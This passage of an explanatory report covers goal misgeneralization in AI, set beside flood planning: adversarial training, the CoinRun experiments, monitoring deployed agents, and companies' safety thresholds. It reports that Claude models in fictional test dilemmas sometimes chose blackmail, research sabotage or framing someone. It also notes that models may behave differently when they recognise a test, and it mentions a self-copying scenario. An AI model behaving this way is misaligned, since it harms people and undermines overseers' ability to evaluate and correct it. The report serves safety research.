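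The adversary can work without information about the proxy goal, but it needs to select levels for high regret rather than low scores, because some levels are impossible. An impossible level has zero regret, since no policy could do better there, so selecting for high regret avoids it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that selected for low scores, walls separated the mouse from the cheese in about 80% of the levels it stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents then failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

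### Tests in three grid worlds

The researchers tested these ideas in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with comparisons at 0% and 100%. The last column gives the share that average-reward training needed to avoid the failure.

| Game | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
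| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. This shows that they had learned the wrong goal rather than become incompetent.

The researchers compared average-reward training with two kinds of adversary. One, robust prioritized level replay, samples levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores up to 4,096 of the highest-regret levels for the agent to practise on. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so it can produce many similar levels from one useful one.

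Both adversaries usually prevented the failure at lower shares of distinguishing levels than average-reward training needed. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked when the share was 1%. The strongest version, which combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible score, worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Training with an adversary took about twice as long, but the extra time doesn't explain the difference. In Cheese on a Dish, most of the regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than average-reward training did after 1.5 billion.

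But developers usually can't calculate the best possible score exactly, so the researchers' more realistic versions estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average score in a level from the best score it had ever achieved there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than average-reward training. Agents seldom get a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimate of what was possible stayed too low. For example, if an agent has never opened more than one of three chests and now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero although it is missing two chests. The adversary then neglects the levels where the agent has the most to learn.

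*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes wrong estimates of regret as a fundamental challenge for this approach. An adversary can also waste training on levels where the agent does badly because of randomness. The flood wall example has no close equivalent to this problem, since the town can calculate the cost of every wall in every future it lists.

The shares in the table also depend on details of the games, so developers can't treat 1%, 2% or 10% as a general rule. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the proxy goal easier to learn. When the input showed each once, even average-reward training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. The regret-based methods were much less sensitive to how often the input showed the dish.

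### What does the guarantee assume?

The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, so ACCEL's success depended on whether its edits could produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. When the original training mix had no such levels and the edits couldn't create them, the agents learned the wrong goal. With the same kind of training mix, ACCEL prevented the failure when its edits could move the cheese.

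In some runs, the distinguishing levels didn't have to cover all deployment conditions. The researchers restricted the cheese in those levels to a small region around the corner, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere. Average-reward training failed for every region size, but the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded. The theorem doesn't guarantee this success, because the test included levels outside the training set.

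Robust decision making (RDM) has a similar limit. In the flood wall example, adding an extreme future changed the choice of wall. The adversary is better than a fixed sample at finding rare failures because it keeps searching for levels where the current policy does badly. But neither method can find a failure that its simulator can't represent. To find the failure of the assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic, the adversary would have needed a simulator in which meeting in restaurants could become dangerous.

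Language models might widen the range of situations used in training. *COvolve* (2026) uses them to generate both the policies and the training environments in a two-player game. This could save developers from writing each environment, but it can't guarantee that the model will generate the ones needed to teach the intended goal.

The reward also has to be right in the distinguishing levels. That is easy when the task is finding cheese in a maze, but much harder for a chatbot whose reward comes from human ratings. If the raters favour the wrong answer in an unusual case, a model that gives the right answer will appear to have high regret. An adversary would then probably choose more such cases, and training on them would teach the model to stop giving the right answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain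 in rare situations.

The strongest version of the theorem also requires the agent to see everything relevant about its level. Suppose a prize worth 1 point is behind one of two doors and the agent can't tell which. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5 wherever the prize is, and no policy can guarantee less. The agent can then lose up to 0.5 in another level that is fully visible without increasing its largest regret, so training doesn't reward it for improving there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to an existing refinement of minimax regret that could deal with this.

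A town choosing a flood wall is in a similar position. It has to build before it knows which future will occur, so even its best choice has some regret in at least one future, where a different wall would have done better. An agent has an advantage over a fixed wall because it can respond differently to each situation, but it loses that advantage when it can't observe the relevant facts.

### Learning from unlabelled data

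If developers can't produce the new conditions in training, they may still be able to collect observations once those conditions arise. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They trained it on ordinary levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each.

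ACE used these images to construct two possible reward functions. Both fitted the original training, but one rewarded reaching the coin and the other rewarded reaching the end of the level. The agent could show a person a typical high-scoring image for each, and the person could then choose the right function, which takes a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen function.

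The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The mixture of moves to the right serves as a baseline for how often an agent gets the coin by accident. ACE's gain over that baseline was more than four times the ordinary agent's. In one level, ACE turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the far wall.

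Armstrong and colleagues present this as solving the CoinRun problem, but ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Monsters or difficult jumps may have caused some of those misses. The paper doesn't compare ACE with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, which would have shown how many. The algorithm is also proprietary and the result covers only one game, so the evidence is promising but limited.

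The method works only if the intended goal is among the possibilities it constructs and a person can recognise it. Both conditions are easier to meet for "get the coin" than for "give responsible medical advice". Pursuing both possible goals means no person has to choose between them, but it probably helps less when achieving one goal prevents the other.

ACE also needs data from the changed environment before it can correct its goal. Engineers similarly use recent records to update a design flood. An agent can explore 50 levels of a video game without causing harm, but one that manages money or medical records could do damage while it is still collecting data.

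### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

Developers of general-purpose language models can't simulate every situation their models will encounter. Some now try to teach a model why it should behave in a certain way, hoping it will apply those reasons where no rule or example fits.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out this approach for Anthropic's Claude models. It keeps a few firm rules for cases where mistakes would be especially harmful, but generally relies on explanations and judgment. Its example of a bad rule is always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even if that isn't in the person's interest. A model trained to follow this rule might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person. Self-protection would then be a proxy goal, since it leads to the same behaviour as concern for the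 user in most conversations but not in unusual ones. Relying on judgment, however, makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate.

OpenAI made a similar move in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. But a description of intended behaviour doesn't show how models actually behave. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and said it is exploring new training methods.

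Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations favor the same answer. This matters for goal misgeneralization because if honesty, caution and obedience all favor the same reply, a model trained on that example can't learn from it which should prevail when they conflict.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training on reasons. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Earlier Claude models had sometimes done such things. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted as an agent with tools such as email.

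Researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often each copy took the harmful option, averaged over three kinds of test. The amounts of text are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
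| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The comparison between examples with and without reasons suggests that explanations help, and results were similar when every set had the same number of examples. Explanations plausibly help by ruling out some proxies. An example in which a model leaves a compromising email alone fits "don't mention private emails" as well as "don't coerce people", but an explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits the second much better. The responses with reasons may also have been better in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

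The result for advice is the most relevant to unfamiliar conditions, because in training the model only advised a user who faced a dilemma, while in the tests it had to act. This training worked as well as the larger set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model it produced also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19%.

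Training on test-like cases made a good test score less informative about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on those cases. Similarly, a mouse that trains only with cheese in the corner gets a high score whether it has learned to seek the cheese or the corner.

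Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behaved well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Brown and Young found in mazes that goals learned early could persist through later training, and a similar persistence helped the developers here.

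This is good evidence that training on reasons can improve behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. But the method has no guarantee like the minimax-regret theorem, and the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. The tests cover a limited set of scenarios, and a model that has learned to recognise contrived dilemmas might behave better in them than in real use. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

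Good behaviour may also depend on cues that developers didn't intend. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 made harmful choices significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think safety training had partly tied good behaviour to a character named Claude. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training, still gave different answers depending on whether researchers asked what it believed or what Claude believed.

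## How could developers monitor a deployed AI system and decide when to act?

No training method covers every situation a system will meet, so some systems will reach their users with a proxy goal that nobody has noticed. Flood planners decide in advance what to measure, which reading should make them act, and what they will do then. AI developers could copy most of this procedure, but they have to infer a system's goal from its behaviour or internal signals, whereas planners can read sea level from a gauge.

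### The parts of an adaptive plan

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that tidies customers' mailboxes. The company wants it to archive old messages, but the agent has learned to empty the inbox by any means that works. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until a customer's archive is full. Archiving then fails, and half the time the agent deletes the messages instead. The table compares a plan for this hypothetical agent with the plan for the Thames Barrier.

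| Part of the plan | Thames Barrier | Mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Protect London from tidal floods | Delete messages wrongly in at most 1 task in 10,000 |
| Tipping point | The sea level at which the barrier no longer does this | The mix of tasks at which the agent exceeds that rate |
| Monitored quantity | Sea level, surges and yearly closures | Wrongful deletions in a sample of tasks that people check |
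| Trigger | A sea level that leaves enough time to build | A failure rate somewhat below the limit |
| Lead time | About 30 years | Minutes to withdraw a permission, months to retrain |
| Prepared response | Upgrade or replace the barrier | Stop the agent from deleting anything, then retrain it |

The tipping point is a state of the environment in both cases. Because the agent fails in half of the tasks with a full archive,

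failure rate = share of tasks with a full archive × 0.5,

and the company's limit of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a full archive in 0.02% of tasks. Counting full archives is as easy as reading a tide gauge. But a company that knew they caused the problem would simply fix the agent. In practice developers are looking for faults they haven't thought of, so they have to monitor something more general, and every general measure misses some kinds of failure.

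### What can tests before release show?

Suppose the agent is right at the limit and fails once in 10,000 tasks. If the company tries it on 3,000 test tasks before release, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.26.

If an agent wrongly deletes messages in about 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a company that runs 3,000 tests will probably see no failures, yet the agent will make the error about 100 times in its first million tasks after deployment. The chance of seeing at least one failure in those tests is about 26%, the same as the chance of a 100-year flood during a 30-year mortgage. The company would need about 30,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

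These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. If every test mailbox is a new account with an empty archive, even 30,000 tests will miss failures that occur only when the archive is full. If the tests match today's customers but archives fill up over the years, the results will become outdated, as a design flood estimated from an old record does. A tenfold rise in the share of full archives would raise the rate of these failures from 100 to 1,000 per million tasks.

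Five targeted tests with a full archive would have a 97% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 26% for the 3,000 ordinary tests. Developers could look for conditions like this one with scenario discovery, as water planners do, but only among the mailbox features that someone chose to vary. To work out the failure rate in use, the company would still need to know how often customers' archives are full.

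Testing also takes time. Anthropic (2026) describes assessing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. These tests all measure what a model can do. Testing what it pursues is harder, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two.

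### Can a developer observe a goal in use?

After release, developers can check a sample of the system's actions. They can collect data much faster than hydrologists, who get only one annual flood per year. If the mailbox agent does a million tasks a month and the company checks 100,000 of them, it should find about 10 wrongful deletions if the rate is at the limit and 20 if the rate doubles. Suppose the company raises an alarm at 16 or more, a count that chance would produce less than 5% of the time at the old rate. It then has about an 84% chance of detecting the doubling within a month. A trend test on annual floods can have a lower chance of detecting a change even with 60 years of data.

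The result depends heavily on how many tasks the company checks. If it checks 10,000 a month, it expects one failure at the limit and two after the failure rate doubles, and the same kind of alarm would detect the change only 14% of the time. The checkers also have to recognise failures. A customer may not notice that a message was deleted until months later, and an agent that gives subtly bad medical or financial advice may leave no obvious sign.

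Developers can also monitor the inputs. Software can compare each new situation with the training data and flag those that look unfamiliar, which warns the developer before anything has gone wrong. But most unfamiliar situations are harmless. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is dangerous, and the detector flags 90% of the dangerous tasks and 5% of the others. In a million tasks it will flag 900 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be about dangerous tasks. The detector can also miss a distinguishing situation made of familiar parts. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level looks much like the coins, walls and gaps that the agent saw in training, although their arrangement is new.

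Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from the numbers inside it. In principle, this could reveal a proxy goal while the system is still behaving well, which no behavioural check can do. For example, the distance measure that Li and colleagues calculated before fine-tuning gave some indication of which questions would later draw harmful answers, but such a correlation doesn't identify a goal. Researchers often train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise a property from a network's internal numbers, which requires examples where they already know whether the property is present. Different parts of a system may also follow different proxies, as the actor and critic did in CoinRun.

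Developers will probably need to monitor behaviour, inputs and internal signals. Behaviour checks measure the harm itself but detect it late. Input monitoring gives earlier warning but covers only the environment. Internal signals might give the earliest warning, but they are the hardest to interpret.

### How early should the trigger be?

The trigger for a rising sea allows a fixed amount for each year of lead time and detection delay. AI failures can instead grow by multiplication, because use spreads and conditions change for many customers at once. If the failure rate doubles at regular intervals, then

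trigger = tolerable rate × 2^(−(lead time + detection delay) / doubling time).

Suppose the mailbox agent starts well below the limit, its failure rate doubles every three months, and detection and retraining together take three months. The exponent is −1, so the company should act when the failure rate reaches half the tolerable rate, or 1 in 20,000. At a million tasks a month, the agent will still wrongly delete messages about 216 times during those three months. If detection and retraining took six months, the trigger would be a quarter of the tolerable rate.

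If the company has misjudged the doubling time and the failure rate actually doubles every month, the rate grows eightfold in three months and reaches four times the limit before the retrained agent is ready. Setting the trigger lower gives the company more time, but it loses part of that time because lower rates take longer to measure. For example, if it checks 100,000 tasks a month and wants to see ten failures before it acts, it needs one month at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and two months at half that rate.

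A failure rate can also jump, with no gradual rise to watch, when a developer releases a new version or a new group of customers starts using the system. The best protection then is a fast response. Retraining takes months, but the company needs only minutes to withdraw the agent's permission to delete. If detection and this first response together take one month, the company can wait until the rate reaches 79% of the limit, and it can retrain the agent afterwards without further deletions.

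*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a mathematical version of prepared responses. Before deployment, developers compute a small set of policies for an environment whose exact behaviour they don't know. While the system runs, a rule chooses among them as evidence accumulates. The portfolio's regret in each possible environment is how far its best policy for that environment falls short of the optimal one.

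The flood wall example shows why this helps. If the town could wait to see which future occurred and then choose the low or high wall, its largest regret would be only 4, the same as for the raisable wall. A developer can swap software in a way that a town can't swap walls after a flood. But the selection rule still needs evidence that distinguishes the possible environments, and policies trained the same way may share a proxy goal.

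### Agents that ask for help

An agent could also do some of the monitoring itself by handing control to a person or a more reliable system when it is unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) tested this with CoinRun agents that had learned to run to the end of the level, and compared several rules for when an agent should call on a supervisor.

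Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the rules that relied on the agent's internal state tended to trigger requests only after the agent had made a mistake. Further analysis suggested that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. The agent had never needed to notice the coin in training, so passing it caused no uncertainty.

This limitation is serious for goal misgeneralization because an agent with a proxy goal can be confident and wrong, whereas an agent that lacks a skill may well be uncertain about what to do. The mailbox agent, for example, has a way to empty the inbox and no reason to be uncertain. A rule that compares the situation with the training data might do better than one that relies on the agent's confidence, but it would also produce more false alarms.

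Several of the same researchers continued this work in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). In their benchmark, an agent in a new environment has to decide when to consult an expert it didn't practise with during training. This is closer to real deployment, where developers can't rehearse every request for help.

Asking people for help also takes staff time. If the mailbox agent asks about 1% of its million monthly tasks and each answer takes two minutes, the company needs about 330 hours of work a month, or roughly two full-time staff. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue among the weaknesses of systems that depend on human consent. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully and approve a harmful one.

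### Operating limits and planned changes

Makers of automated vehicles avoid some unfamiliar conditions by limiting the vehicles to an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system. California requires manufacturers to declare this domain and to design vehicles that can't drive themselves outside it. If conditions move outside the domain during a journey, a partly automated car prompts its driver to take over, and a driverless one has to stop safely.

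This resembles a tipping point with a prepared response, and it works because a car can measure much of what matters, such as its position, its speed and whether it is raining. A general-purpose language model has no comparable set of conditions to measure. Its developer can't list every subject users will raise, and a distinguishing situation may involve a subject already on the list. For example, the pandemic made restaurants dangerous without changing the wording of a request to arrange dinner.

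Developers can limit the actions of such systems more easily than the situations they encounter. Syed and colleagues sort uses by how much harm a failure could do, from providing information that a reader can easily verify to making irreversible decisions in healthcare or critical infrastructure. They warn against applying safeguards meant for the mildest uses to the most dangerous ones, and propose checks that a system must pass at each of six phases, from specification to monitoring after release. Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme. Limiting actions according to potential harm doesn't require developers to know the system's goal, since an agent that can't delete messages won't delete them whatever goal it has learned.

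Makers of medical software in the United States can get some changes approved in advance, which shortens the lead time. Medical devices normally need new authorisation for a significant change, but a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

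An approved recalibration plan would let the maker of the program that diagnoses influenza from fever respond much sooner to an epidemic. Similarly, London can prepare designs and reserve land before it needs a new barrier. But the recalibration plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, and a proxy goal is by definition unforeseen. The plan might still authorise a general response, such as returning to an earlier version, when monitoring shows an unexplained drop in accuracy.

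### Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

The largest AI developers have published their own triggers for action, each deciding in advance that a model with certain dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes OpenAI's High and Critical risk levels, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, and the numbered AI Safety Levels that Anthropic began with.

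These thresholds mostly track what a model can do, so they show when a wrong goal would matter but not whether the model has one. This is true even of the threshold closest to goal misgeneralization in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It covers AI systems with enough autonomy, skill at subterfuge and access to sensitive assets that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe, whether deliberately or not. Anthropic promises to report on such systems' abilities and tendencies and on its own monitoring. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that sabotage won't happen. It expects these arguments to rely at first on the systems' limited abilities, and later on restricted access, monitoring and evidence about the systems' tendencies.

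Even an AI system's abilities have proved hard to compare with a fixed threshold. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. It had applied the stronger safeguards in unclear cases anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had only a weak argument for persuading other companies or governments to act.

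Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means about 81-fold growth in a year, because two normal years would give 9 × 9.

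In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, and that most of the relevant researchers in both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. On November 6, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's findings showed Anthropic had crossed it.

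Four days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and the overall pace of its progress, not its observations of current models. The day before the filing, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

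Acting on an expectation is reasonable when measurements arrive late. The filing says that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, and an earlier version acknowledged that Anthropic had recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. London's planners also rely on an expected acceleration, in sea-level rise, that tide gauges don't yet show. Anyone can examine the climate projections behind the Thames plan, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw this evidence could often interpret it in more than one way.

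The responses Anthropic had prepared for this threshold include ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of critical AI development work, which AI systems search for worrying behaviour, and assessments of its models' tendencies that use interpretability. After declaring the threshold met, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be useful, each with a less demanding response. A series of smaller steps depends less on getting one reading exactly right, an idea flood planners would recognise.

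### Planning for AI without a forecast

Other researchers want to bring robust decision making (RDM) and adaptive pathways into AI governance more directly. Mengesha argues that company policies control each company's own releases but don't prepare anyone for a failure that spreads between organisations. For instance, if a model copied itself to outside computers without gaining further abilities, it would be unclear how dangerous it was and who should respond.

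Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. A government body would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Like RDM, the registry doesn't require the participants to agree on how likely each scenario is.

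In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach for governments. They collected scenarios in four classes of threat: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. Within each class, they chose scenarios to cover all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features. They then rated how useful government capabilities would be in each scenario and ranked the capabilities under several decision rules.

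Most rules ranked the measures in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed systems qualified in 32%, more than any other measure. If the general pattern holds, a government could start preparing before it has decided how much risk to accept. But the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and they describe the results as illustrative.

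The most worrying finding is that some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only about 28% of the time, so a prepared response can be likely to fail even when each capability looks strong on its own.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) found that prominent AI governance frameworks provide for revision but don't specify what information should lead to one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, calls its AI risk framework a "living document". These frameworks have reviews but lack the triggers used in dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP). *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends building in ways to revise and reverse AI policies from the start, and warns that early rules can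 lock in a course that is hard for later rules to correct.

### Rewritten thresholds

A company that sets its own thresholds for action can also change them. Anthropic lists four revisions to its policy between April and July 2026, after the February rewrite. The first reworded the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic said the change clarified the definition without significantly altering its substance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, but he would still like them to honour the thresholds as written.

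An adaptive plan has to be open to revision. The Environment Agency, for example, moved its Thames deadlines in 2023 because it had learned more about the sea and about construction times. Revision is a warning sign when a threshold is moved just as a model approaches it, particularly by the company that would lose out by acting.

Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but concludes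 that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep.

Mengesha's registry would make quiet changes harder, because each plan would carry a date and outsiders could compare versions. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. But Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist precise triggers, which limit their freedom of action. A badly set trigger can raise false alarms, which damage its credibility, or miss real problems, which lets harm accumulate.

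### Overloaded fallbacks

Copies of the same AI model share the same faults, so a change in the world can affect all of them at once. Prepared responses often assume that failures arrive one at a time. Suppose the mailbox agent usually asks about 1% of its tasks, and two staff members can answer the resulting 10,000 requests a month. If an email provider changes how its archives work and the agent starts asking about 20% of its tasks, the company will suddenly need about 40 people. If it doesn't have them, it must let customers wait or let the agent proceed without an answer.

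In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo, so many requests came in at once that some answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Developers can reduce this risk by sizing their support for a failure that affects many copies at once, rather than for an average day, or by choosing a fallback that needs no human answer. The mailbox agent could leave messages where they are whenever an archive is full, which would do little harm even if every copy did it on the same morning. Stopping is a safe fallback for one self-driving car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping together can block an ambulance.

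## What if the system or its environment changes in response to the design?

The town in the flood wall example compared three walls across several futures and assumed that its choice of wall wouldn't affect which future occurred. That assumption is reasonable for the climate, but not for the people who live behind the wall. If they feel safer and build more houses there, the next flood that rises over the wall will do more damage.

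A forecast of outside change leaves out changes that the design itself causes. AI developers face these when people behave differently once an AI system is in wide use, and when a system changes by learning from its users.

### What people build behind a levee

The geographer Gilbert White described the levee effect in 1942. A levee makes floods rarer, so more people settle behind it and fewer of them prepare for a flood. When a flood exceeds the levee, it causes more damage than it would have before the levee was built.

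Suppose a town floods in 5% of years and each flood costs $100 million, for an average loss of $5 million a year. A levee cuts the chance of a flood to 1% and the average loss to $1 million. If new building then raises the damage from a flood to $300 million, the average loss rises to $3 million, which is still less than before the levee, but each flood does three times the damage. If floods later grow until the levee fails in 3% of years, the average loss reaches $9 million, more than before the levee was built, though larger floods would have hurt an unprotected town too.

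*The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) simulated this process across the European Union. In one version, governments considered raising their dikes only after a flood, while in the other they reviewed them every six years. Households could flood-proof an existing home or build a new one raised above the ground. They overestimated the risk just after a flood and underestimated it after several years without one.

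With regular reviews, average losses to homes in 2050 were about €4.5 billion a year, compared with €10 billion when governments waited for a flood. But floods large enough to exceed the defences did more damage, on average 4.4% more for a 100-year flood and 8.6% more for a 1,000-year flood. In a quarter of regions the increase was at least 10%. This was mainly because households protected themselves less. The average share of residential buildings with their own protection fell from 39% to 36%, and in the least protected quarter of regions it fell from 16% to 11%.

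In the simulation, regulation largely removed the problem. When governments also required builders to raise new homes, typical damage from these large floods was within 2% of the damage under governments that waited. Incentives that led households to judge the risk correctly worked even better, reducing typical damage by 9% to 21%.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared thousands of US levees with decades of land-cover maps in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*. Urban growth on the protected floodplains sped up by 62% after construction, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to federal laws that discouraged building on floodplains. The comparison can't fully establish that levees caused the growth, because a town that expects to grow has more reason to build one.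 The team acknowledges in a separate account of the work, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, that it measured urban growth and not flood risk.

Many other studies have the same limitation. *When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies and found that about 70% reported conclusive evidence of the effect, while 5% found that it was absent or that something had reduced it. But 43% looked only at how many people or buildings were in the flood's path. Fusinato and colleagues argue that growth in those numbers alone can't prove the effect, because the residents may also have become better prepared.

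The size of the effect remains uncertain. In simulations by Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (*Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, 2025), it depended heavily on household behavior, such as how much households dislike risk. Levees can still be well worth building. Researchers led by UC Davis estimated that the levees in one district on the Mississippi prevent $51 million of damage a year.

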